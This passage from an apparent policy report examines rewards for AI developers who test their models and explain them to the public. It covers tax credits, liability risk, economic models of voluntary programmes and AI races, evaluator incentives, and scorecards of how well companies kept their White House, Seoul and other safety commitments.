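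The orphan drug credit uses the expensive design, a credit on all qualifying spending. The general federal research credit covers only spending above a base. Under its simplified version, a company gets 14% of whatever it spends above half of its average for the previous three years. If that average was $80 million, the base is $40 million, and a company spending $100 million gets 14% of $60 million, or $8.4 million. However, an extra dollar of research this year raises the base for the next three years, which cancels about half of the 14 cents it earned. A fixed base avoids this problem but quickly becomes outdated in an industry whose budgets grow as fast as AI's.

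Safety research is hard to define for a tax credit because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Arbel concedes the difficulty and proposes outside attestation and audits, then argues that companies would be irrational to divert modest safety subsidies into capabilities research, given the risk to their reputations. But a company could claim the credit without diverting anything by relabelling work it was already doing, which would take only some accountants' time. An incremental credit limits this problem if the tax authorities apply the same definition to earlier years, because the relabelled work then also raises the base.

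Arbel also suggests a credit for buyers. A business that uses a certified AI service might get 10% of its bill back, or $100,000 a year on $1 million of spending. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would have to earn the certificate too, much as Korean and Japanese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. The credit would reach companies that American regulators cannot, but it depends on a meaningful certificate, and Arbel admits that nobody has a comprehensive set of criteria for one yet.

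Recognition is the cheapest reward. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for AI safety, given to perhaps three organisations a year that publish some of their safety practices or tools, and a public leaderboard of who solves recognised safety problems first. Arbel thinks companies cannot game prestige as they can a tax credit, because they cannot consistently fake the technical achievement. This is too optimistic about leaderboards, because safety scores often rise with general ability, so the company with the strongest model could rank first without doing any more for safety than its rivals. A medal that judges award for a published technique is harder to win that way, but a president could more easily give it out as a favour.

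### Which rewards reach the public

Few of these schemes ask companies to explain anything to ordinary people, as the table shows.

| Scheme | Outside testing | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | Not needed; the company's own tests count | Nothing in return for the testing defence |
| California SB 813, as signed | Audit by a designated organisation | Nothing from the company |
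| Connecticut pilot | Verification by an approved organisation | Participation that is "transparent to the public" |
| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | Verification by a licensed organisation | A list of verified models, in the verifier's report |
| RISE Act (bill) | None | Model card and model specification |
| SAFETY Act | Review by Homeland Security | A list of approved products |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Summaries of safety documents, where needed to manage risk |

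The RISE Act requires companies to publish by far the most, but it requires no outside testing. Its documents are technical, and the only clear guide it requires is for professionals. Connecticut combines outside verification with some public transparency, but it leaves open whether a company must explain its results or only disclose that it took part. None of the seven laws and bills rewards a company for describing in plain words how its AI works, what it gets wrong and how the company uses it.

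Texas requires government agencies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, in a conspicuous notice written in "plain language" and free of manipulative design. Health care providers must give patients a similar notice. These duties have a narrow purpose, but a legislature could use the same wording as a condition of a reward. For example, it could give a verified company the benefit of Connecticut's evidence rule only if the company also published a one-page summary of the verifier's findings that an ordinary customer could understand.

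### The risk of saying too much

A company that makes promises to consumers about its AI practices takes on a legal risk that it would avoid by saying nothing. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Commission considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and it does not have to prove intent. States have similar laws, many of which let consumers sue.

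A developer's website might say that outside experts test every model before release. If the developer later releases an update before they have tested it, the Commission could treat the statement as deceptive, even though no law required outside testing. A competitor that did no testing and never mentioned it would have made no false statement.

The Commission has long enforced voluntary promises in this way, especially about privacy. A first case usually ends in an order that governs the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and the large fines come from breaking that order. Facebook agreed to an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The Commission has also brought cases over claims about AI. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the product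 performed as well as a human lawyer.

Legal liability for false promises gives consumers a good reason to believe specific ones, but it also gives companies a good reason to avoid making them. A company's lawyers will prefer "we are committed to rigorous testing" to "an outside laboratory tests every model for at least two weeks" because the first is harder to prove false. Public documents can also supply evidence to plaintiffs. If a model card admits that the chatbot makes mistakes about drug combinations, a patient who sues over such a mistake will quote it to show that the developer knew.

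A government that wants companies to explain their AI plainly has to reduce the legal risk of doing so without letting them mislead people. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so staying silent is no longer safer. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A voluntary scheme could combine that exception with the RISE Act's 30-day deadline for updating documents. A company would then be protected if it promptly corrected an honest mistake, but not if it knew a statement was false or didn't correct it.

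A company that promises "We always test before release" has to keep that promise in circumstances it can't foresee, such as a rival launching early. It runs less risk of deceiving consumers if it publishes a dated fact that it can check first, such as "Between 3 and 17 August an outside laboratory tested this model, and it gave wrong answers to 4% of questions about medicines." A customer deciding whether to ask the chatbot about painkillers also learns more from the dated statement.

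## What economic models predict

Economists have studied voluntary programmes since the 1990s, mostly as a way to control pollution. Their models can show how a sensible-looking reward might fail, but they can't predict how much testing a given tax credit would produce, because nobody has measured most of the quantities involved.

### One company's choice

A company that is free to refuse outside testing will accept it if the gains at least match the costs. It gains a product benefit (extra sales, for example), the incentive itself and relief from any regulation that joining averts. It pays for the testing and for the delay to its launch. So it joins if:

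product benefit + incentive + avoided regulation ≥ testing cost + cost of delay

In a hypothetical example, testing a new AI model costs a developer $3 million in staff time and computing, and launching two weeks late costs it $10 million in lost sales. Customers who prefer tested models bring in an extra $6 million. No legislature is considering a law, so joining has no value as a way to avoid regulation. Joining would therefore cost $13 million and bring in $6 million, so the developer will join only if the incentive is worth at least $7 million.

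The cost of delay is the largest of these figures and varies the most. A developer well ahead of its rivals may lose almost nothing in two weeks, while one whose rival is about to launch may lose far more than $10 million. A reward that is big enough in March could therefore be too small in June. The government can also reduce the reward needed by shortening the delay. If officials finished the tests in one week and that halved the loss, the developer would need only $2 million.

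*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses build on a developer's AI model and bear costs when it misbehaves. These businesses will pay more for access to a safer model, so the developer invests in safety to charge a higher fee. Competition among the businesses generally raises that investment. But a business has little reason to pay extra to prevent harm to strangers, so this market pressure is probably weakest for the dangers that worry governments most.

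### Who gets the money

Suppose six of ten developers already let outsiders test their models. The government offers $10 million to every developer that does so, and two more join. It pays the eight companies a total of $80 million, or $40 million for each new participant. The original six receive $60 million of that for doing what they did before.

Officials can't easily exclude companies that would have joined without the money, since any company can claim that it would have refused. Lyon and Maxwell (2000) include this problem in a model of pollution programmes in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. Firms in the model have different clean-up costs, and the government has to pay the same subsidy to every firm that cleans up, including those that did so before the programme began.

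A bigger reward makes each extra participant more expensive, because the companies already willing to join get the higher payment too. If raising the offer to $14 million persuaded one of the two remaining developers, the government would pay nine companies a total of $126 million, $46 million more than it would have paid the first eight. For this reason, the best subsidy in Lyon and Maxwell's model is smaller than the harm each polluter does, and fewer firms join than would be ideal.

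The $80 million is a transfer from taxpayers to companies, so the loss to society is the economic damage done by raising the money. If every dollar of tax revenue costs the economy an extra 30 cents, that damage is $24 million. Before administrative expenses, the programme then benefits society overall if each of the two added tests is worth at least $12 million more to the public than it costs the company.

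Protection from lawsuits uses no tax revenue, but it also rewards companies that would have joined anyway. If all eight companies get this protection and six would have joined without it, people harmed by those six lose compensation and get no extra testing in return.

### The threat of a law

The possibility of a law can encourage companies to join a voluntary program, much as a reward can. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), later published as the journal article *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), models a polluter that bargains with a regulator while a legislature considers legislation.

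In the example above, suppose a testing law would cost the developer $35 million and has a 20% chance of passing unless the developer volunteers. Avoiding that risk is worth $7 million, so the developer joins without any reward. If the chance rises to 40%, avoiding it is worth $14 million, and the regulator can ask for another $7 million of effort, such as longer tests.

Segerson and Miceli find that when a regulator deals with a single polluting firm, there is always some voluntary agreement that benefits both. How much clean-up it requires depends on how likely a law is if they don't agree. If a law is likely enough, the firm may agree to the ideal level of clean-up. The existence of an agreement is therefore weak evidence of success, because the two sides can reach one even when a law is unlikely, on terms that cost the firm almost nothing.

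Companies can also weaken the threat of regulation themselves. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) assume that consumers must spend time and money to campaign politically, so firms can improve their conduct just enough that a campaign no longer seems worthwhile. In the model in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, early self-regulation makes society better off if the regulator can only impose a binding rule, but worse off if the regulator settles for a voluntary agreement. AI companies that sign a pledge without penalties and then bargain over incentives could therefore leave the public worse off.

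*Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, the chance that a law passes depends on competing lobbying by polluters and environmentalists, but the two sides still reach an agreement more efficient than the quota the legislature would have imposed.

The bills before Congress give frontier AI companies some incentive to join voluntary programs to avoid regulation, but the White House has reduced that incentive by disavowing compulsory licensing.

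### Leaving it to the others

A law would bind the whole industry, so if some companies avert it by acting voluntarily, the others benefit without doing anything. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. Cutting emissions reduces a firm's profit by the square of the cut, so a cut of 2 units costs $4 and a cut of 4 units costs $16. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will tax both firms $4 a unit if they don't achieve this voluntarily. If one firm makes the whole cut, it earns $84 while the other still earns $100.

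| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| A stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If B joins, A does better by staying out, but if B stays out, A does better by making the whole cut alone than by paying the tax. The stable outcome is therefore that exactly one firm joins. The industry meets the target, but the firms together earn $184 instead of the $192 they would earn by sharing the work. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm that acts alone earns $36, the same as it would under the tax, so neither firm joining is also a stable outcome.

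Dawson and Segerson extend the result to many firms and conclude that free riding does not stop a voluntary programme from reaching its target. This conclusion does not carry over to AI. A pollution regulator cares about total pollution, so one firm can clean up on behalf of another, but testing Anthropic's model twice does not make another company's untested model safer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly argues that audits bring some benefits when only a few companies take part but need wide participation to bring all of them.

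*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that developers post a bond before joining a reporting scheme and get the money back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. This should discourage companies from leaving, but it gives those that prefer to stay out no reason to join.

A better remedy for that company is an agreement that binds nobody until every major developer has signed. In the table, A would then get $96 for signing and $64 for refusing, because B would no longer do the work alone if A refused. The clause has to be binding, since B would otherwise still be tempted to go ahead for $84. Competitors who signed such an agreement would also need to worry about antitrust law.

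### When a reward displaces a law

Lyon and Maxwell's model has a further result that matters more for AI policy. They had in mind the Clinton administration's 1993 proposal for an energy tax. Manufacturers organised a coalition of 1,400 lobbying groups against the tax, and the administration withdrew it. Later that year, the administration announced voluntary programmes and $200 million a year in subsidies for energy efficiency.

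The game has three stages. Firms first decide whether to clean up on their own. The regulator then decides whether to propose a pollution tax, which is less likely to pass the more the industry stands to lose from it. If the tax does not pass, the regulator can offer a subsidy to firms that clean up.

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, firms sometimes clean up early to prevent a tax, but never to prevent a subsidy, because they want the subsidy. If firms know the government prefers subsidies, they lose their reason to act early. Lyon and Maxwell call this replacing the threat of a tax with "the threat of a handout". As a result, society can end up worse off even when the subsidy is a slightly better policy than the tax.

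The subsidy also increases opposition to the tax, because a firm that expects the subsidy if the tax fails will lobby harder against the tax. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's compulsory audits, which would add little to what they already spend. If they received $10 million a year under a voluntary programme that a mandate would replace, they would have a $10 million-a-year incentive to oppose the mandate. This is an objection to Arbel's claim that rewards don't rule out other policies, and the simplest way to meet it is to let companies keep the reward for a few years after a law passes.

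Lyon and Maxwell think subsidised programmes are better than doing nothing when a good law can't pass, and work best when public money is cheap to raise and the cost of complying is low and similar across firms. Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. A federal mandate is hard to pass, and the tests are cheap relative to the companies' revenues, but the cost of delay varies greatly with a company's position in the race. The model also assumes many small firms selling at a fixed world price to buyers who ignore pollution, which poorly describes a market with a few well-known AI companies.

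In *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, Lyon and Maxwell (2007) acknowledged growing evidence that public voluntary programmes often barely change what participants do, but argued against abolishing them. Field studies that find effects generally find small ones, according to *Motivating without Mandates*.

### Why silence should look bad

A company with good results may not need a reward to publish them for consumers. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, such a company would publish them without one.

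Suppose four chatbots answer 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% of questions about medicines correctly, and only the companies know which chatbot has which score. If no company publishes its score, customers expect the average, 80%, from each chatbot. The company with 95% therefore gains by publishing. Customers now expect 75% from the other three, so the company with 85% publishes too. The remaining two average 70%, so the company with 75% publishes. Customers can then work out that the last company has the worst chatbot. In this example, the incentive to publish good scores leads to disclosure without a law or subsidy.

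The argument depends on customers being able to trust what companies publish, but AI companies often make it hard to check. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes developers that publish extensive documents while their contracts restrict outside evaluation. Cohere's terms of use, for example, limit benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports connected the cutoff to benchmarking. Developers also change models after release without saying so, so a test score may no longer be accurate a few months later.

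Publishing must also have almost no downside for the company. Otherwise, a company with good results may have an innocent reason for keeping quiet, and customers can no longer assume that silence means bad results. AI companies have two such reasons, since precise statements expose them to claims of deception and some safety findings would help criminals. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to share general lessons widely but keep detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They also suggested encouraging reporting through safe harbours, which are rules that protect companies from liability.

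In the example, every customer cares about one number, but a real chatbot has hundreds of qualities and its maker can choose which to report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to advertise. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed evaluations of how well their safeguards work. A customer who sees many excellent scores may not notice that the medical score is missing.

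Finally, customers have to infer something from a company's silence, and many don't. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) cites research on food labels, where makers of healthier products disclose voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often don't and apparently still keep some customers. Compulsory labels shifted demand. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and AI companies, and finds that companies can shift growing risks onto users unless the right institutions are in place.

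These failures suggest that a government should reward companies for verified results on a standard test, reported in a standard form. Paying them to publish more would mostly produce longer documents. If the government also kept a public list of developers that declined to take part, customers would again have a reason to draw conclusions from a company's silence. The list would cost very little, and companies might take the test and report their results to stay off it.

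### Paying for the task that is easy to count

The two conditions of the proposal can also work against each other. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A strong reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the others. For example, a school that pays teachers for exam results may get better results but less curious pupils.

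Officials can count outside tests, but it is much harder to judge whether an explanation gives customers an accurate idea of what a chatbot gets wrong. Suppose a company has five people working on testing and five on explanations. The government starts paying $1 million for each completed test, so the company moves three people from explanations to testing. The program looks very successful in the government's records because they include the completed tests but not the decline in the quality of explanations.

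Holmström and Milgrom's result depends on the tasks competing for the same effort. Testing can also help a company explain its practices by producing the facts it needs, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can hire more writers. For frontier developers, the main conflict is probably between earning the reward and being candid. If a company is rewarded for passing tests, describing a failure frankly puts the reward at risk. The government can avoid this by rewarding companies for taking the tests and publishing an honest summary, whatever the results.

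*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) makes a similar separation in a model of government purchasing. A vendor separately chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to reduce the risk of harm. The buyer sets a minimum for auditability. A vendor can meet that minimum by keeping excellent records of a dangerous system, although those records make it easier for a regulator to find evidence and impose a penalty after something goes wrong.

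### Rewards and penalties in a race

In a race, the cost of delay depends on whether the rival slows down too, rather than being a fixed sum as assumed so far. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers competing for a large prize, such as dominance of a market, over about 100 rounds. In each round a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost a little and keep its speed at 1, or skips them and moves faster. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

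The table below shows a developer's approximate average payoff per round with a prize of 10,000, a reckless speed of 1.5 and a 60% risk of disaster. It leaves out the small sums that developers earn and spend along the way.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is reckless | 60 | 30 |

A developer earns more by being reckless whatever its rival does, so both are reckless and earn 30 each, when they could have earned 50 each by being safe. At this speed, the conflict exists when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers tend to choose safety on their own. Below 33%, two reckless developers earn more than two safe ones, so Han and colleagues count recklessness as the better outcome. But they count only the developers' payoffs and leave out harm to the public, so the 33% threshold is far too high for a technology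 that could injure outsiders.

In the model, safe developers can influence their rivals, but doing so slows their own development. A developer can penalise a reckless rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting misconduct, or reward a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. The model simulates 100 developers who copy whichever strategy is earning more.

In the middle zone, penalties usually reduce recklessness more than rewards do, and strong penalties work even when they set the punisher back as much as the target. But when risk is low, effective penalties suppress risk-taking that is beneficial in the model, which rewards never do. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when a technology's risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

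However, rewards work only if they are large and speed up the recipient by more than they slow down the giver. In one example where they work, the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, which makes a safe developer up to four times as fast. By the model's formula, a developer that gives such rewards can compete with reckless ones when the risk is above about 44%, compared with 78% for a safe developer that gives no rewards. Developers that accept help without giving any do even better, so few keep giving. A government that paid for the rewards would solve that problem.

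In the model, these rewards work by making safe developers faster than reckless ones, and a tax credit that arrives the following spring does not speed up a launch. Faster test results or quicker security clearances come closer to what the model requires. This fits the earlier example, where cutting the delay by a week had the same effect as $5 million in cash.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, adapt the model to pledges. Two developers can agree to be safe, but only if both accept. A developer that refuses can be reckless without penalty, while its partner or an outside institution slows down one that accepts and then cheats. In the middle zone, this produces more safety than penalties alone, and it doesn't restrict low-risk innovation. The arrangement works only if someone detects and punishes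 cheating. The White House Accord has no penalties, so for now the nearest substitute is the law against deceiving consumers, which applies only to what companies say publicly.

The race may be less winner-take-all than these models assume. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that advanced AI may support several coexisting solutions instead of a single winner. If coming second still pays well, a company loses less by waiting for its test results, so a smaller reward is enough to persuade it to wait.

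### Paying evaluators to be vigilant

Rewarding companies for testing does little good if the tester misses problems. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to include private evaluators whom the government licenses and pays. An evaluator either invests in good tools and staff, at a cost of 1 unit, and catches reckless developers 60% of the time, or saves the money and catches nobody. Developers see this choice before deciding how to behave.

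Bova and colleagues compare two ways of spending 1.2 per developer. A bounty pays the evaluator only when it catches recklessness. What they call vigilant incentives always pay the evaluator, but it must return the money if it turns out to have missed recklessness. The table shows the evaluator's profit, calculated from their formulas.

| How developers behave | Bounty, careful evaluator | Bounty, careless evaluator | Vigilant, careful evaluator | Vigilant, careless evaluator |
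|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the evaluator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always reckless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Some developers behave safely only when the evaluator is careful. If evaluators are paid a bounty for catching reckless developers, a careful one catches nobody and earns no bounty. Evaluators then stop being careful, and developers become reckless again. Under vigilant incentives, a careful evaluator of these developers keeps its reward and a careless one has to return it, so being careful earns more. The scheme still isn't perfect, because a careless evaluator earns more once developers are reliably safe. In the simulations, evaluators sometimes grow complacent and recklessness returns.

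The payment to evaluators has to exceed the extra cost of being careful, which is set to 1 in the model. If it is much higher, evaluators keep policing developers even where faster development would be better in the model. A government that did all the evaluating itself would eliminate recklessness in the middle zone but over-regulate far more outside it. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to outsiders, over-regulation is no longer an important concern and larger payments can be justified.

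Two of Bova and colleagues' assumptions are hard to meet in a voluntary programme. Every developer in the model must hire an evaluator, but a real one could refuse to use an evaluator that was too careful. The government must also be able to find out later what an evaluator missed, which requires its own expertise. Bova and colleagues also expect developers, left to themselves, to pay more to evaluators that they think will judge them favourably.

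*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates what can happen when a developer gains influence over its evaluator. In the runs that used language models, the developer's market share rose by about 8 percentage points while its spending on safety fell slightly. These runs assumed no lag in reporting results, which exaggerates the effect.

California's new audit law already bars companies from paying auditors extra for a passing result. But the law does not list missing a dangerous fault as a reason to suspend an auditor, so an honest auditor who misses one probably keeps both the fee and the state's approval. To encourage auditors to look harder for faults, a state could add a public payment on top of the fee, hold it for a year or two, and cancel it if officials found a fault that the auditor should have caught.

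## How far AI companies have kept earlier voluntary promises

In the economic models, a voluntary agreement works only if somebody checks whether companies keep it. Since 2023, AI companies have made several rounds of promises with no penalties for breaking them, and outside researchers have checked how well the companies kept them. On a fairly generous reading, the best companies have done most of what they promised and the average company about half. It is much harder to tell whether the promises changed anything.

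### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven companies accepted the White House's eight commitments in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

Wang and colleagues first had to turn the commitments' loose wording into yes-or-no questions. In the seventh commitment, for example, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. The researchers made each of those four phrases an indicator with its own test. To pass the first, a company had to identify its trust and safety team and publish evidence that the team had either enough resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google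 and Inflection passed. A company that passed two of the four indicators scored 50% on the commitment.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company on every one, which took 480 decisions. Two of the researchers made every decision independently, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps without deducting any for contrary behaviour, so the scores are, if anything, generous. Meta, for example, received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

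The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Half of the companies make no audio or image models, so they automatically passed the four indicators on labelling AI-generated media. Without those points, the average would be 50%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The average score was 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which is counted as zero in the abstract and 100% in the results table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that met the paper's criteria.

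Two indicators are close to the proposal's two conditions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator on sharing information with government, because of their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand what AI is, what it can do and where it falls short, although all 16 had signed a text promising to do this. Every company passed a separate indicator on reporting its models' capabilities.

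### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader and measures how much companies disclose about their main model, from its training data to its users. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average score rose and then fell.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public documents |
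| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies wrote reports for the index |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies wrote reports; researchers searched for the other six |

Much of this movement comes from changes in method. In 2024 companies could earn points for information they first disclosed in their reports, and on average they did so on about 17 indicators. In 2025 the researchers kept only nine of the old indicators, adapted others, added 55 new ones and raised the standard for some answers. For example, a company could once earn a point by loosely describing several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

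Even so, some companies became less open. Fourteen companies wrote reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but not its next one. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, only four of the 13 companies published results of risk tests when they released their models, while 12 published results of capability tests.

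Companies that sell to other businesses were much more open than those that sell to the public. The four business-focused developers averaged 68 points, the seven with both kinds of customer averaged 30, and Midjourney and Meta, which the index treats as consumer companies, averaged 23. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on that model's risks and has staff who will read its documentation, unlike someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. Companies therefore seem to give explanations to the customers who can demand them, which is an argument for spending public incentives on the customers who can't. The index is only indirect evidence for this, because many of its questions concern matters such as water use and data licences, and a company could score badly on those and still explain its chatbot well.

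Scoring companies seems to have led to some additional disclosure. The researchers sent each company a draft of its scores in August 2025, and the average rose by almost 10 points after the companies corrected and added to their answers. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their model weights, partly because the researchers asked about it. These are different companies from Wang and colleagues' 16, so the two results do not measure the same change, but companies gave answers to a narrow, publicly scored question that they had not given after a general promise to the White House.

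### The Seoul safety frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are written policies for dealing with severe risks from their models. Four more companies joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

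Twelve companies have published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) accordingly counts eight signatories that, as of November 2025, had broken their promise to publish one. A grading study by SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, names only six, leaving out IBM and Samsung. Two of the six, Mistral of France and Z.ai of China (formerly Zhipu), still had no framework in June 2026, two years after signing.

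*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company got more credit for writing that it "will" do something than for writing that it "may consider" doing it. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

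Those percentages look worse than they are, because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice and is deliberately hard to meet. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a more useful benchmark. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion from its competitors would score 54%, three times the median, without inventing anything. (SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third, which is worth knowing when reading the ranking.)

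The frameworks are weakest on what the companies promised most clearly. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, since many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most also kept discretion over pausing development and did not make clear who could order a pause. Companies largely kept their promise to publish frameworks, which anyone can check, but wrote them too vaguely for anyone to easily catch a violation.

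Some frameworks have also become weaker. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyberattack tests. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds.

### A retreat from pausing

The most recent general scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI and xAI did worse than in the previous edition, in December 2025, and Meta did better.

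The reviewers' strongest criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative.

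A company may have an honest reason to pledge a pause only if others pause too, since pausing alone could cost it its lead over a less careful rival. But a joint pause needs a trigger, a way to verify that everyone has stopped, and someone to settle disputes. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies' calls for a joint pause did not define the trigger or say who would settle disputes. Without those details, a promise to pause if others do commits a company to almost nothing.

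The index also deserves some scepticism. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, and a company's score depends partly on whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised, and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. The experts chose their own weights within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can see the evidence behind a grade such as Meta's D+ but not the reasoning that led from one to the other, so the grades are harder to check than Wang and colleagues' 480 decisions, each of which can be compared with its evidence.

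The four scorecards look like this side by side.

| Company | White House promises (end of 2024) | Transparency Index (2025) | Seoul framework (2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 41 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | 21% | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | None graded | Not covered |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | 16% | F |
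| Mistral | Did not sign | 18 | None published | F |

The leading laboratories rank in roughly the same order in each assessment, but their scores depend almost entirely on what is assessed and how strictly. One assessment found that OpenAI had kept 83% of its promises, while another gave its safety framework a score of 33%. IBM has the highest score ever recorded on the Transparency Index but was only average on the White House commitments. A government that wanted to reward "responsible" companies would get a different list from each scorecard, so it would do better to specify the conduct it wants.

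### Late and missing system cards

Companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments promised to publish a report with every significant new model. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and it published the model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI had not signed the commitments, but it had promised in its own framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a card. It published one about six weeks later.

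The wording of the promises gave OpenAI a reasonable case for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1. The White House text of July 2023 applies its promises about particular models only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, it does not require a company to report publicly on even the second-best model in the world. When the White House brought in more signatories that September, it changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, but GPT-4.1 would still have been exempt.

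But a great many people use cheaper and older models, and they need to know what those models get wrong just as much. A limit designed for testing dangerous abilities therefore makes little sense for explanations to consumers. An incentive with both conditions could define the models it covers by their capabilities for the testing and by their number of users for the explanations. It would also need to count a report only if it comes out on or before the day of release.

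### Did the promises change anything?

None of these studies drew on inside access to the companies, and only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about how they met it. A company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it therefore scores zero, the same as a company that leaves them on an open server. Secrecy can be sensible here, since a detailed account of the defences might help a thief. A company can also publish an impressive policy and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues concede that they may underrate careful companies with thin documents and overrate careless ones with thorough documents, and that outsiders can't tell which is which without independent audits.

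It is also unclear what companies would have done if they had promised nothing. All 16 signatories reported their models' capabilities, and they would almost certainly have done so anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, before companies were asked for them at the Seoul summit. A company could score 80% by changing its practices a great deal or by promising to do what it already did.

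The seven companies that signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023 scored an average of 69% for keeping them, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The first group's two-month head start cannot explain much of that gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before scoring. Wang and colleagues think the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

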